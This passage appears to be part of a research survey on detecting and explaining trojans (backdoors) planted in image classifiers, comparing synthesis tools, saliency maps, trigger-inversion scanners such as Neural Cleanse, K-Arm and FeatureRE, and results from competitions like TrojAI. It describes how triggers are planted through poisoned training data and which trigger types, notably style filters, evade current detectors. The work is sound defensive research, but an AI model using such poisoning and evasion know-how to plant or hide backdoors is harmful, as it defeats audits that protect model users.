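| Clownfish | Albatross | Clownfish in the water | 92% | 54% |
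| Green star | Orangutan | Green star-shaped object | 45% | 63% |
| Strawberry | Goose | Piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% | 49% |
| Jaguar | Vizsla | Dog standing in the grass with a toy | 13% | 22% |
| Elephant skin | Ice cream | Plate of food with a banana | 5% | 3% |
| Jellybeans | Ruler | Dog sitting in a basket with a cake | 27% | 33% |
| Wood grain | Capuchin | Many birds on a tree branch | 5% | 14% |
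| Fork | Cicada | Fork on a plate | 85% | 90% |
| Apple | Bucket | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% | 1% |
| Sandwich | Cellphone | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% | 3% |
| Donut | Spoonbill | Three donuts in a bag | 76% | 6% |

FEUD's advantage comes from four trojans: the smiley face, the clownfish, the sandwich and the donut. Almost nobody had recognized the sandwich or the donut in the plain patches. On the other eight trojans, FEUD did about as well as the plain patches or worse. Nobody has measured how much of FEUD's advantage comes from the redrawing and how much from the improved first stage.

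FEUD's caption names the green star trigger exactly, yet fewer than half of the participants picked it. Nearly everyone should have found the star if they had read the caption, so they probably saw only the redrawn images, where the star may have become less clear. Auditors would benefit from seeing the caption and the image together.

Reese and colleagues write that the team designed FEUD mainly for patches and that it struggled with other types of trigger. Their own figures support this only for styles, where FEUD averaged 12.5%, the same as guessing. It averaged 63% on natural features and 59% on patches.

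All four style captions are wrong, and two of them may describe the target class instead of the trigger. The jaguar style makes the network label images "vizsla", a breed of dog, and the caption mentions a dog. Elephant skin makes it label them "ice cream", and the caption mentions a plate of food. The penalty for resembling the target class may have been too weak in these cases. The wrong captions are as fluent and specific as the correct ones, so an auditor who didn't know the answers would have no reason to trust "fork on a plate" more than "dog standing in the grass with a toy", and might test the network with photographs of dogs and toys.

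The other entries also failed on the style trojans. In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people find all the patch and natural-feature trojans, while the style trojans "remain elusive". Here, a trojan counts as found if at least one method did well on it, even if others did poorly. FEUD, for example, scored only 17% on the strawberry and 3% on the apple.

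### Guessing the secret triggers

Five entrants named at least one secret trigger correctly. The fifth, Hieu Minh Nguyen, used SNAFUE, the 2022 method that searches for photographs resembling synthetic patches. The table lists all their guesses, with wrong ones in italics.

| | Trojan 1 | Trojan 2 | Trojan 3 | Trojan 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | |
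| Target class | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag | |
| Trojan success rate | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% | |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* | 1 |

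Fifteen of the twenty guesses are right. This overstates how well researchers do in general, because the organizers list only entrants who got something right and don't say how many others tried. Still, luck can't explain the score, because the entrants had to come up with answers like "carrot" without the eight options that the survey participants chose from.

The chair trojan had the lowest success rate of the secret trojans, but four of the five entrants found it. Only three found the potted plant trojan, which had the highest. As with the twelve public trojans, a higher success rate didn't make a trojan easier to find.

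Several of the wrong guesses look like ordinary features of the target class. Boxing gloves go with punching bags, and barrels and baskets are shaped roughly like drums. A patch that resembles a boxing glove might push any ImageNet classifier toward "punching bag", even one without a trojan. So the tools may have found real associations in the network instead of the planted trojans.

The entrants ranked differently on the secret trojans than in the survey. TextCAVs came third in the survey but identified every secret trigger, and Prototype Generation came last but identified three out of four. This gives some support to Casper's view that survey results are a lower bound on what experts can do. Tagade and Rumbelow knew what kinds of images their method tends to produce, and they could try other settings and decide which of several objects in an image didn't belong there. The survey participants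 had ten images and no explanation. But the two groups were also working on different trojans. The secret ones were all natural features, the type that people had found most easily in 2023, so the secret challenge provides no evidence on styles.

An expert can also check a guess before submitting it, which matters more than it may seem. Suppose an entrant suspects that chairs set off the "coho salmon" trojan. At a success rate of 17.6%, the chance that the network labels at least one of 20 photographs of chairs "coho salmon" is

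$$1 - (1 - 0.176)^{20} \approx 0.98$$

A healthy network would hardly ever label a chair as a salmon, so even one such label is nearly conclusive evidence of a trojan. The published natural triggers were all common objects. An entrant could have collected 20 photographs of each of 500 everyday objects and run all 10,000 through the network, without using any interpretability tool. There is no sign that anyone did this. But because the rules allowed any method, a correct guess is evidence about the whole procedure, including the person, and only indirectly about the images or words that a tool produced. The crowd survey, by contrast, leaves out the expert and measures only the tool's output.

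### What a clean reference network adds

Only two entries found all four secret triggers, and they were also the only two that compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This doesn't prove that the comparison explains their success, since there were only five entries and the methods differ in many other ways. But the comparison should prevent the kind of wrong guesses that were made. If boxing gloves raise the score for "punching bag" in both networks, they can't be the trigger the attacker added.

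RFLA-Gen2's guesses may have come from the comparison. "Wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" are names of ImageNet classes, while the official triggers were "spoon" and "potted plant". Yun and colleagues may have found these names by checking which classes the trojaned network had begun to confuse with "lawn mower" and "punching bag".

The comparison was unusually easy in the competition because the trojaned network was a lightly fine-tuned ResNet-50, and clean ResNet-50s are free to download. Both networks have the same classes, and most of the large differences between them for a given target class probably come from the poisoned data.

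An auditor may be in the same position when a supplier has lightly modified a well-known public model and the original is available. If the supplier has retrained the model for a new purpose, such as reading X-rays, the original has no output for the new classes, so there is nothing to subtract. If the supplier trained the model from scratch, there may be no clean version. The auditor could train one on other data, but networks trained on different data will differ in many harmless ways, and each difference would look like a possible trigger.

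Comparing a network with a reference network can hide flaws that arise in ordinary training. If a network learned from its training photographs to recognize cows by the grass behind them, another network trained on the same photographs probably did too. Subtracting one from the other would then remove "grass" from the list along with legitimate features such as "horns". Because the comparison reveals what someone changed, the high scores on the secret trojans are better evidence that a method can detect tampering than that it can find spurious features.

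Nicolson and colleagues later tested TextCAVs on a bias of the second kind that they planted themselves. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognize lung and heart conditions in chest X-rays, including atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They then trained a second, biased version after removing from the training data every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device. On a test set with the same bias, the second network appeared to detect atelectasis well, with an AUC of 0.81 (AUC measures how well a score separates sick patients from healthy ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the unaltered test set, its AUC was only 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the standard network.

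They used 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports as candidate concepts, ranked them by sensitivity for each condition without subtracting anything, and read the top 50. For atelectasis, 44 of the biased network's top 50 sentences referred to support devices, compared with 13 of the standard network's. Only 4% of the biased network's sentences concerned the disease itself, compared with 56% of the standard network's.

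An auditor could have noticed this problem without the standard network, because only 4% of the top sentences for atelectasis were relevant, compared with 76% to 100% for the biased network's other four outputs. A real audit would be harder. Nicolson and colleagues judged the sentences themselves, knowing what they had planted, and the device accompanied every case of the disease in their data. They also acknowledge that some top sentences were irrelevant even in the standard network, and they list three possible causes: the classifier may really use unexpected features, the map from CLIP may be inaccurate, or the gradients may be noisy.

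### Later use of the benchmark

A brief search found no replication of the trojan survey on another network between 2024 and 2026, and no version for vision transformers, a common alternative to convolutional networks. Reese and colleagues reprinted FEUD's competition results in 2026 but added no new survey. The X-ray study reuses a method from the competition, but not the trojaned network or the survey.

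The methods are not specific to the ResNet-50. TextCAVs needs a linear final layer, which vision transformers normally have, and the patch methods need only gradients. Repeating the survey would require planting new trojans and paying several hundred participants. Casper and colleagues suggested extending such tests to language models and to systems in use. SaTML 2024 hosted a separate competition on trojans in language models.

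## Saliency maps and other explanation tools on planted flaws

With the best synthesis tool, 47% of survey participants identified the right trigger. The most common other explanation tool to compare it with is the saliency map. Casper and colleagues tested sixteen saliency methods on their patch trojans. These methods need an image to work on, so the researchers gave them photographs that already contained the trigger and checked whether each method marked it.

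### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

The methods came from Captum, a public software library. The team ran them on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 (an older 19-layer classifier) with the same patch trojans. They used 100 photographs with a trigger patch, none of them from the target class. Because they had pasted in the patches themselves, they could write the right answer as a mask $g$ that equals 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. Each method produced an attribution map $a$ with a number between −1 and 1 for every pixel, and the score was the Pearson correlation between map and mask:

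$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}$$

A map scores 1 if it has one value on the patch and a single lower value everywhere else. A map unrelated to the patch scores about 0.

The baseline was an edge detector, which marks the places where brightness changes sharply. It never runs the network, so its map contains no information about what the network relies on, and a saliency method should beat it easily. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Five others (plain gradient saliency, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling) were modestly better on average, and the remaining ten were not.

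Six of the sixteen methods change parts of the image and record how the output changes, and five of those six beat the baseline on average. The other ten use gradients, and only the simplest of them beat the baseline, the pixel-gradient map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which is too small to remove a clownfish from the image. Removing the clownfish tests more directly whether it affects the output, which may explain the difference.

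Occlusion is the most literal version of that test. The program slides a blank window $W$ across the photograph and records how far the logit of the predicted class falls at each position:

$$\Delta_W = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus W})$$

Here $x_{\setminus W}$ is the photograph with the window blanked out. A pixel's score is the average of $\Delta_W$ over the windows that cover it. Suppose the network labels a photograph of a teapot "albatross" only because of a clownfish patch. Blanking out the teapot's handle doesn't change the label, but blanking out the clownfish makes the "albatross" logit drop sharply. Patch trojans are the easiest case for this method because a single compact region decides the output almost alone.

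Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with small features, large features and sets of features. If an image contains two triggers and either is enough, blanking out one barely changes the classifier's output. An image repainted in the style of wood grain would still be mostly wood grain after any one window was blanked out.

The scoring also favors occlusion, because it rewards solid blocks over scattered pixels. The patch covers about 8% of the photograph. By the formula above, a map that marks a solid 96 by 96 pixel block around the 64 by 64 patch scores 0.63. A map that marks one pixel in ten inside the patch, and nothing outside it, scores only 0.30, although a person would see at once where the dots are. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so some of the ten methods that failed may have pointed to the trigger more clearly than their scores suggest.

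### Why the two scores can't be compared

The saliency test measures how well a map overlaps a known region in photographs that contain the trigger, and it involves no human participants. The survey counted people who picked the trigger after seeing images that a tool had made without any such photograph. A correlation of 0.47 therefore can't be compared with a recognition rate of 47%. The saliency test also covers only patch trojans, because its score needs a region to compare the map with. For a style trojan, the mask would be 1 everywhere and the correlation would be undefined.

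Casper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than saliency methods. The synthesis tools did have less to work with, since they had no data with the trigger, but the claim that they do more is harder to defend. Someone looking at a teapot with a clownfish pasted on it can name the clownfish without any tool, so a survey built on saliency maps of such photographs would probably have given rates near 100% and revealed little about the maps. The case for synthesis is that it can work without the trigger, and this test doesn't show that it is better when the trigger is available.

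### Comparing a network's pictures with those of normal networks

One can also test explanation tools without supplying the trigger, by asking whether their output for a flawed network looks unusual. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained twelve normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, and gathered 24 anomalous ones. For a given photograph, let $z$ be a tool's picture for the suspect network and $z_1, \dots, z_{12}$ its pictures for the normal ones. The anomaly score, with $n = 12$, is

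$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

where $d$ is a distance between images that agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. A score well above 1 means that the suspect's picture differs from the normal pictures more than they differ from one another. A tool detects a network if the average score over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than that of every normal network. Under this rule, a thirteenth normal network would set off the alarm by luck about one time in 13.

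Four of the five tools were saliency methods. Only the fifth, Caricatures, synthesizes images. It takes a photograph $x$ and looks for a new image $x'$ that excites a chosen layer in the same pattern:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \; f_\ell(x') \cdot f_\ell(x)$$

The vector $f_\ell(x)$ holds the activations of layer $\ell$. Caricatures therefore shows how a layer represents a photograph the user already has. Unlike the nine tools in the trojan survey, it doesn't search for what triggers a class.

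The table gives the number of anomalous networks each tool detected. The ten "stark" networks came from changes such as training on very noisy images, and most of them did visibly worse on ordinary validation photographs. The other fourteen performed almost normally on those photographs, except for one trained on images that all had the class number printed on them.

| Tool | Stark (10) | Backdoor (6) | Class number printed on some or all images (4) | Faces blurred in training (1) | One class missing from training (3) |
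|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor needs least help with the stark networks, since an accuracy test would expose most of them. No tool detected more than half of the rest. The best result came from Caricatures, which flagged all six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs, without any image of the trigger. But it needed twelve clean networks for comparison, and a high score shows only that something is odd, not what the trigger looks like. It also depended on averaging over seven layers, two of which detected none of the six on their own.

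Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so they put more weight on the failures than on the successes. They planted half of their backdoors by poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, around a thousand times the share poisoned for a patch trojan in the 2023 experiment. Real networks also differ in architecture and training settings as well as random seed, which would make a flaw harder to distinguish from normal variation.

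Denain and Steinhardt then ran a second test with images that contained the trigger, checking whether the anomaly score was higher on 40 of these than on 40 ordinary images. For the backdoors, the four saliency methods reached an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. This result can be reconciled with the sixteen-method test because a noisy map can change a great deal when a trigger appears without marking its outline neatly. In a comment added after the 2023 trojan paper appeared, Denain and Steinhardt note that most saliency methods in that paper did approximately locate the trigger, even though they lost to the baseline.

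Integrated Gradients scored between 0.77 and 0.85 on the printed class numbers when 10% to 50% of the training images had the number, but only 0.42 when all of them did. The drop surprised Denain and Steinhardt. It probably happened because a network trained entirely on numbered images also handles ordinary photographs strangely, so its pictures look abnormal for both groups.

### Flaws the user suspects and flaws the user doesn't

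Whether an explanation helps may depend on what its reader already suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that grades knee arthritis from X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. To build such networks, they trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as spurious if adding the signal to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

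Four saliency methods mostly marked the tag in tagged images. On hand X-rays, their maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map showing only the tag (the maximum is 1, and unrelated images score close to 0). With the blurred background, the similarity fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. The maps also gave false alarms for normal networks, which ignored the tag. Their maps of tagged images had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal map across the three tasks. A tag is a conspicuous object with sharp edges, and the edge-detector result suggests that saliency methods may mark such objects whether or not the network uses them.

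To test whether the maps would help an engineer who has no tagged images, the team compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on clean images. They conclude that the maps would not reveal the tag or the stripes. The results are less clear than that, because three of the four methods had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. The maps of the two networks therefore did differ, but whether an engineer would notice depends on how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

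They also tried TCAV, a test by Kim and colleagues that uses example photographs to measure a network's sensitivity to a concept, such as stripes. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it gave fewer false alarms than the saliency methods. But the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the bones a radiologist looks at, were statistically indistinguishable between spurious and normal networks, so they would not prompt a user to test for a tag.

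Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings for the spurious classifier.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 |
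| SmoothGrad saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the classifier. The tools made the others more hesitant, but a rating of 3 is neutral, not a rejection.

Unlike a trojan's trigger, an ordinary spurious feature usually appears in the auditor's own images, but it is hard to notice among thousands of saliency maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that helps by clustering the maps of many images so that a person can inspect a few of the classifier's typical strategies.

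The information may also be present in a form that people can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier, in place of a human judge, to tell from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. They used images of simple computer-generated shapes and trained 100 networks of each kind for every planted signal. On one of the two datasets, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time from saliency maps alone, even for images from unaffected classes without the signal, where a person would see nothing wrong. However, it had been trained on 70 networks with the same signal it then had to detect, so this was not a test of finding an unknown flaw.

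*Hide and Seek* (2026) gives further reason to doubt concept scores. It describes classifiers trained on images in which a coloured block revealed the class in 0% to 100% of cases, in steps of 10 percentage points. As the classifiers rely more on the block, a faithful method should give less weight to real concepts. The correlation between TCAV's scores and the measured change in the classifiers was −0.42 on one dataset and 0.27 on the other. With eleven classifiers per dataset, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. PCBM, which fits a simple stand-in model to named concepts, did worse on one dataset. Its weights for real concepts rose sharply at 100%, when the classifier had stopped working on clean images.

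### Tracing a shortcut back to the training images

Training feature attribution looks for the flaw in the training set instead of the test image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, begin by scoring how much each training example $z$ influenced the prediction on a test example $z'$:

$$S(z, z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z), \, \nabla_\theta L(z')\big)$$

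Each gradient is the direction in which a change to the network's weights $\theta$ would raise the loss $L$ on that example fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Training on $z$ therefore also helps with $z'$ if the two gradients point the same way, and hurts if they point in opposite ways. The method then computes how strongly $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image and draws the result as a map. The map shows which part of which training image mattered for this prediction.

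To check the maps, Bacha and George took pairs of training and test images, kept only the 20% of the training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, and trained the network for one more step on those pixels. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. With a random 20% of the pixels, it rose by 0.083.

They then planted a shortcut in a network that tells sheep from cows by putting a red square in the corner of its training photographs of sheep. The network often labelled sheep as cows when the square was missing. For one such sheep, the saliency method Grad-CAM mainly marked the animal, which didn't reveal that the missing square caused the error. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and their saliency maps marked the square.

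This works because a model that relies on a shortcut makes errors on ordinary photographs that lack the cue, and the auditor can trace those errors. A trojan causes errors only when its trigger is present, so an auditor without the trigger has no error to start from. In a further test on small images, Bacha and George planted a patch on a growing share of dog pictures, and their maps concentrated more and more on the patch. But they started from ship pictures to which they had added the patch, so they supplied the trigger themselves.

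The method also requires the training data, which someone who downloads a finished network usually doesn't have. Someone who does have the data may not need the method to find trojans as strong as those in the 2023 experiment. Scrolling through the training images labelled "bullfrog", for example, would have revealed the smiley face.

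## Programs that look for trojans without a human reader

Casper's team needed 1,000 paid participants to test nine tools on one network. If a program could do the participants' job, such tests would be cheap, and auditors could run them on every class of every network they receive. Some researchers have given the synthesized images to a second network that names what they show. Others have built programs that only decide whether a network has a trojan.

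### CLIP takes the survey

Casper and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to CLIP, the pair of image and text networks behind TextCAVs. CLIP turns each synthesized image $v$ into an embedding $e(v)$ and does the same for the eight options $o_1, \dots, o_8$. The picture options for patch and style trojans go through its image network, and the word options for natural features go through its text network. CLIP's confidence in option $j$ is

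$$q_j = \frac{e^{\tau \cos(e(v),\, e(o_j))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{\tau \cos(e(v),\, e(o_k))}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. This is the softmax again, with similarities in place of logits. For seven of the nine tools, the score is CLIP's average confidence in the right option over the ten images. The two tools that visualize inner neurons show a different neuron in each image, so for these the researchers used only the image that CLIP classified most confidently.

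People did better than CLIP, and more consistently. Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials remain the best standard until automated judges improve. But part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a person's answer counts as right or wrong while CLIP gets partial credit. Suppose the right option has a similarity of 0.30 to the image and the other seven have 0.28. CLIP's confidence in the right option is 51% with $\tau = 100$ and 15% with $\tau = 10$. CLIP ranks the right option first in both cases, so 100 people who saw the same similarities would all choose it and score 100%.

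Averaging over ten images lowers the score further. If one image shows a clear fork (confidence 0.95) and the other nine are useless (0.125 each), CLIP's average confidence is 0.21. A person who saw the same ten images would probably pick the fork.

An automated judge that scores lower than people could still be useful if it ranked the tools in the same order. A developer could test hundreds of versions of a tool on it and pay for a human survey only at the end. But the developer could end up fitting the tool to the judge. For example, FEUD's correct caption for the green star came from a program based on CLIP, but only 45% of people picked the star. CLIP may well have detected the star because it was also used to make those images.

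### Captions for sets of images

Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the version of the task that has no list of options. They took five sets of ten photographs that SNAFUE had identified as fooling a ResNet-18 with no planted trojans. BLIP, a captioning network, described each photograph separately. From each set's ten captions, ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, then summarized what all or most of the images had in common.

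The summaries were right for two sets, which showed cats and young children. For a set of black and white objects and a set of red cars, the summaries included the objects but left out most of the qualities that mattered, such as the colour. The fifth set shared a pattern of parallel bars, but ChatGPT's answer was that there was no common theme. The researchers judged people clearly superior at this task, but they tested only five sets and, with no planted triggers, had to check the summaries against their own reading of the images.

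The failures probably come from captioning the images before summarizing them. A caption for a photograph of a red car may mention a parked car but not its colour, and if the captions omit the colour, a summary of them can't recover it. Current vision-language models can take in ten images at once, which avoids this problem. The published answers to the 2023 survey would be a good test of whether these models interpret synthesized images as people do, because the answers give a human recognition rate for each tool on each trojan.

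### Searching for a trigger in every class

Detection programs don't need to identify what an image shows. Most of those that synthesize anything, including TABOR and its predecessor Neural Cleanse, use trigger inversion, a search for a small pattern that makes the network assign any image to a chosen class. Neural Cleanse runs this search for every class and compares the results, because even a clean network yields a trigger for each one. A planted trigger should be much smaller than the rest, since the network has learned to choose the class from that trigger alone.

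A common way to decide what counts as "much smaller" uses the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. If $s_c$ is the size of the trigger found for class $c$ and $\tilde{s}$ is the median size over all classes, the anomaly score is

$$A_c = \frac{\tilde{s} - s_c}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_k |s_k - \tilde{s}|}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. In a made-up network with nine classes, the trigger sizes are 40, 90, 95, 98, 100, 103, 105, 110 and 112 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. The class with the 40-pixel trigger scores 8.1, and the next highest score is 1.3.

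With a cut-off of 2, a clean network whose trigger sizes followed a bell curve would average about 0.2 false alarms among ten classes and 23 among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers. Scanning time also grows with the number of classes, because each one needs its own search. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, works on one class at a time and tends to return to classes whose triggers are small or shrinking fast, with some randomness so that it doesn't abandon the right class too early. The final report by Reese and colleagues puts the saving in scanning time at 62% to 99%. In one of their networks, the target class had a larger trigger than many others until the fifth round.

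Small triggers also turn up in networks that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call these natural triggers and describe a filter for them, Ex-Ray. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a network label gulls as albatrosses. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between gull and albatross photographs, also swap the labels. It then does the same for gulls with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch works through an ordinary difference between the birds, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as a natural trigger. The filter raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

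Ex-Ray discards triggers that reflect natural differences between classes. This is sensible in a search for tampering, but an auditor looking for ordinary flaws may want those triggers. If a network tells albatrosses from gulls by the open sea behind them, Ex-Ray would count the sea as a natural difference and discard a trigger based on it. Subtracting a clean network's scores, as two of the 2024 competition entries did, has the same drawback.

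### Triggers that change the whole image

A fixed mask and pattern can't describe a style trojan, so Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search from the pixels to the network's activations. Their program, FeatureRE, relies on the observation that a universal trigger works whatever else the photograph contains. Certain neurons should therefore take nearly the same values on every image with the trigger, while the others vary with the content.

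FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer into a first part $A$, which turns an image into activations, and a second part $B$, which turns activations into a label. It then looks for a mask $m$ over the activations and an image-to-image network $F$ that repaints photographs:

$$\min_{F,\,m} \; L\big(B((1-m) \odot a + m \odot t),\; y_t\big) \qquad \text{with} \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}\big(m \odot A(F(x))\big)$$

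Here $a$ holds the activations of a clean photograph, $y_t$ is the suspected target class, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The program overwrites the masked activations with the values $t$ and checks whether the label changes to $y_t$. These values must be the average activations that real photographs produce after $F$ has repainted them. Three constraints keep the repainted photographs close to the originals, the masked activations nearly constant, and the mask small. If the result sends more than 80% of photographs to $y_t$, FeatureRE reports a trojan.

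The table shows how many of 20 trojaned networks each of three programs found for each kind of trigger, with the number of false alarms on 20 clean networks in brackets. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes.

| Trigger | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 20 (3) | 20 (0) | 20 (1) |
| Image filter over the whole picture | 5 (3) | 0 (0) | 18 (1) |
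| Slight warping of the picture | 3 (3) | 9 (0) | 18 (1) |
| Pattern that differs from image to image | 3 (3) | 2 (0) | 19 (1) |

All three programs find the patches, but only FeatureRE does well on the other trojans. The image filters resemble the style trojans of the 2023 experiment, which survey participants almost never recognized, so a program may be able to detect a kind of trojan that people can't identify from synthesized images. FeatureRE's repainted photographs could in principle show a person what the filter looks like, but the published detection rates don't measure whether anyone could identify it from those photographs.

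Wang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93%. The average covers the four CIFAR-10 tests in the table, one test on handwritten digits and one on traffic signs, with 20 networks in each of the last two, but it leaves out ImageNet. The ImageNet test used only ten networks and a version of the dataset with 200 classes. FeatureRE found four of the five trojans there without a false alarm. One more error would have lowered its accuracy from 90% to 80%, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would do on a full ImageNet classifier. The false-alarm counts in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because each program's count is the same in every row, which suggests that all four rows share one set of 20 clean networks.

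### Classifiers trained on synthesized images

A detector can also learn from examples which synthesized images indicate a trojan. *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) uses activation maximization to synthesize two images for each class, one that raises the logit as far as possible and another that lowers it, with penalties for extreme and noisy pixels. An ImageNet classifier yields 2,000 images. A second network receives them all, stacked like the colour channels of one picture, and classifies the network they came from as clean or trojaned. It is trained on images from many classifiers of both kinds.

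To test a trojan detector on ImageNet, Hussein and colleagues fine-tuned 1,200 vision transformers, half of them with a trojan. They trained the detector on 1,000 of these and tested it on the other 200. It reached an AUC of 0.94, while K-Arm reached 0.51 on the same networks, about the same as guessing. On CIFAR-10 and a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, the best versions of the detector reached AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00.

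Images that lowered a logit were more useful to the detector than images that raised one. On ImageNet, the AUC was 0.82 with only the first kind and 0.73 with only the second. Hussein and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to suppress "goldfish" may be to add the trigger, which pushes the network toward another class. The trigger helps raise a logit only when the class is the target. In their CIFAR-10 examples, where the triggers sat in the corners, the corners of the logit-lowering images show clear traces of them. Someone could repeat the 2023 survey with images that lower the logits of other classes, which might show the trigger without the target's ordinary features.

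The planted trojans were very strong, however. Each trigger was a random blotch of colour, 32 pixels wide, on 1% of the training photographs. These roughly 11,500 images all had the target label, compared with about 1,150 genuine photographs of the target class, so ten in eleven images with that label contained the trigger. In the 2023 experiment, only about a quarter of the images labelled "bullfrog" had a smiley face on them. The blotches in the test networks came from the same random procedure as those in the training networks, so the result doesn't show that the detector would notice a trigger such as a clownfish or a fork.

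The method also needs many networks to learn from. In a separate experiment on the 200-class miniature, training on 250 networks worked nearly as well as training on 1,000, but training on 100 was noticeably worse. When the suspect networks had a different architecture from the training networks, the AUC fell to between 0.8 and 0.9.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A competition at NeurIPS in 2022 treated detecting a trojan and describing it as separate tasks. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 teams submitted entries. Each team received thousands of small networks that classified handwritten digits, traffic signs or tiny photographs, with labelled examples to learn from. The table compares the winners with the best existing method in three of the tasks.

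| Task | Score | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trojan? | AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Which class is the target? | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Where is the trigger, and what shape? | Overlap with the true region | 6.6% | 28.4% |

The overlap is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover. If a program predicts a square of the right size but 56% of its width too far to one side, the overlap is 28%. The best programs therefore identified almost perfectly which networks had trojans, and usually identified the target class, but they located the trigger only roughly. Even a perfect score on the third task would not have revealed anything about the trigger's content. The triggers were random pixels, so a person would have had nothing to recognize.

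The winning detection team mostly didn't synthesize anything. For the digit and photograph networks, it computed simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and trained a basic predictor on them. This worked because the team had hundreds of examples of the same kind of network, half of them trojaned. The challenge also included trojans built to be hard to detect. Existing detectors failed on these, but the entrants wrote new ones that worked.

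The second task matters for the human surveys because every tool in them received the target class as a hint. A program that reliably named the class could supply that hint in a real audit. But the challenge networks had at most 100 classes and one target class each, whereas the network in the 2023 experiment has 16 target classes.

### What TrojAI found in six years

TrojAI, a U.S. intelligence community programme, ran a series of test rounds between 2020 and 2024 on image classifiers, object detectors, language models and other systems. In most rounds, research teams submitted programs that estimated how likely each of many hidden networks was to contain a trojan. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

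One of the two most successful approaches is to analyze the network's weights. The team from the University of California, San Diego, that won the 2022 challenge examined only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. The activations that enter this layer usually can't be negative, and a universal trojan has to send every kind of photograph to the target class when the trigger is present. The target's row therefore accumulates positive weights, and its sum stands out from the others. The team used a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample, so a network with 16 target classes among 1,000 would need a different test.

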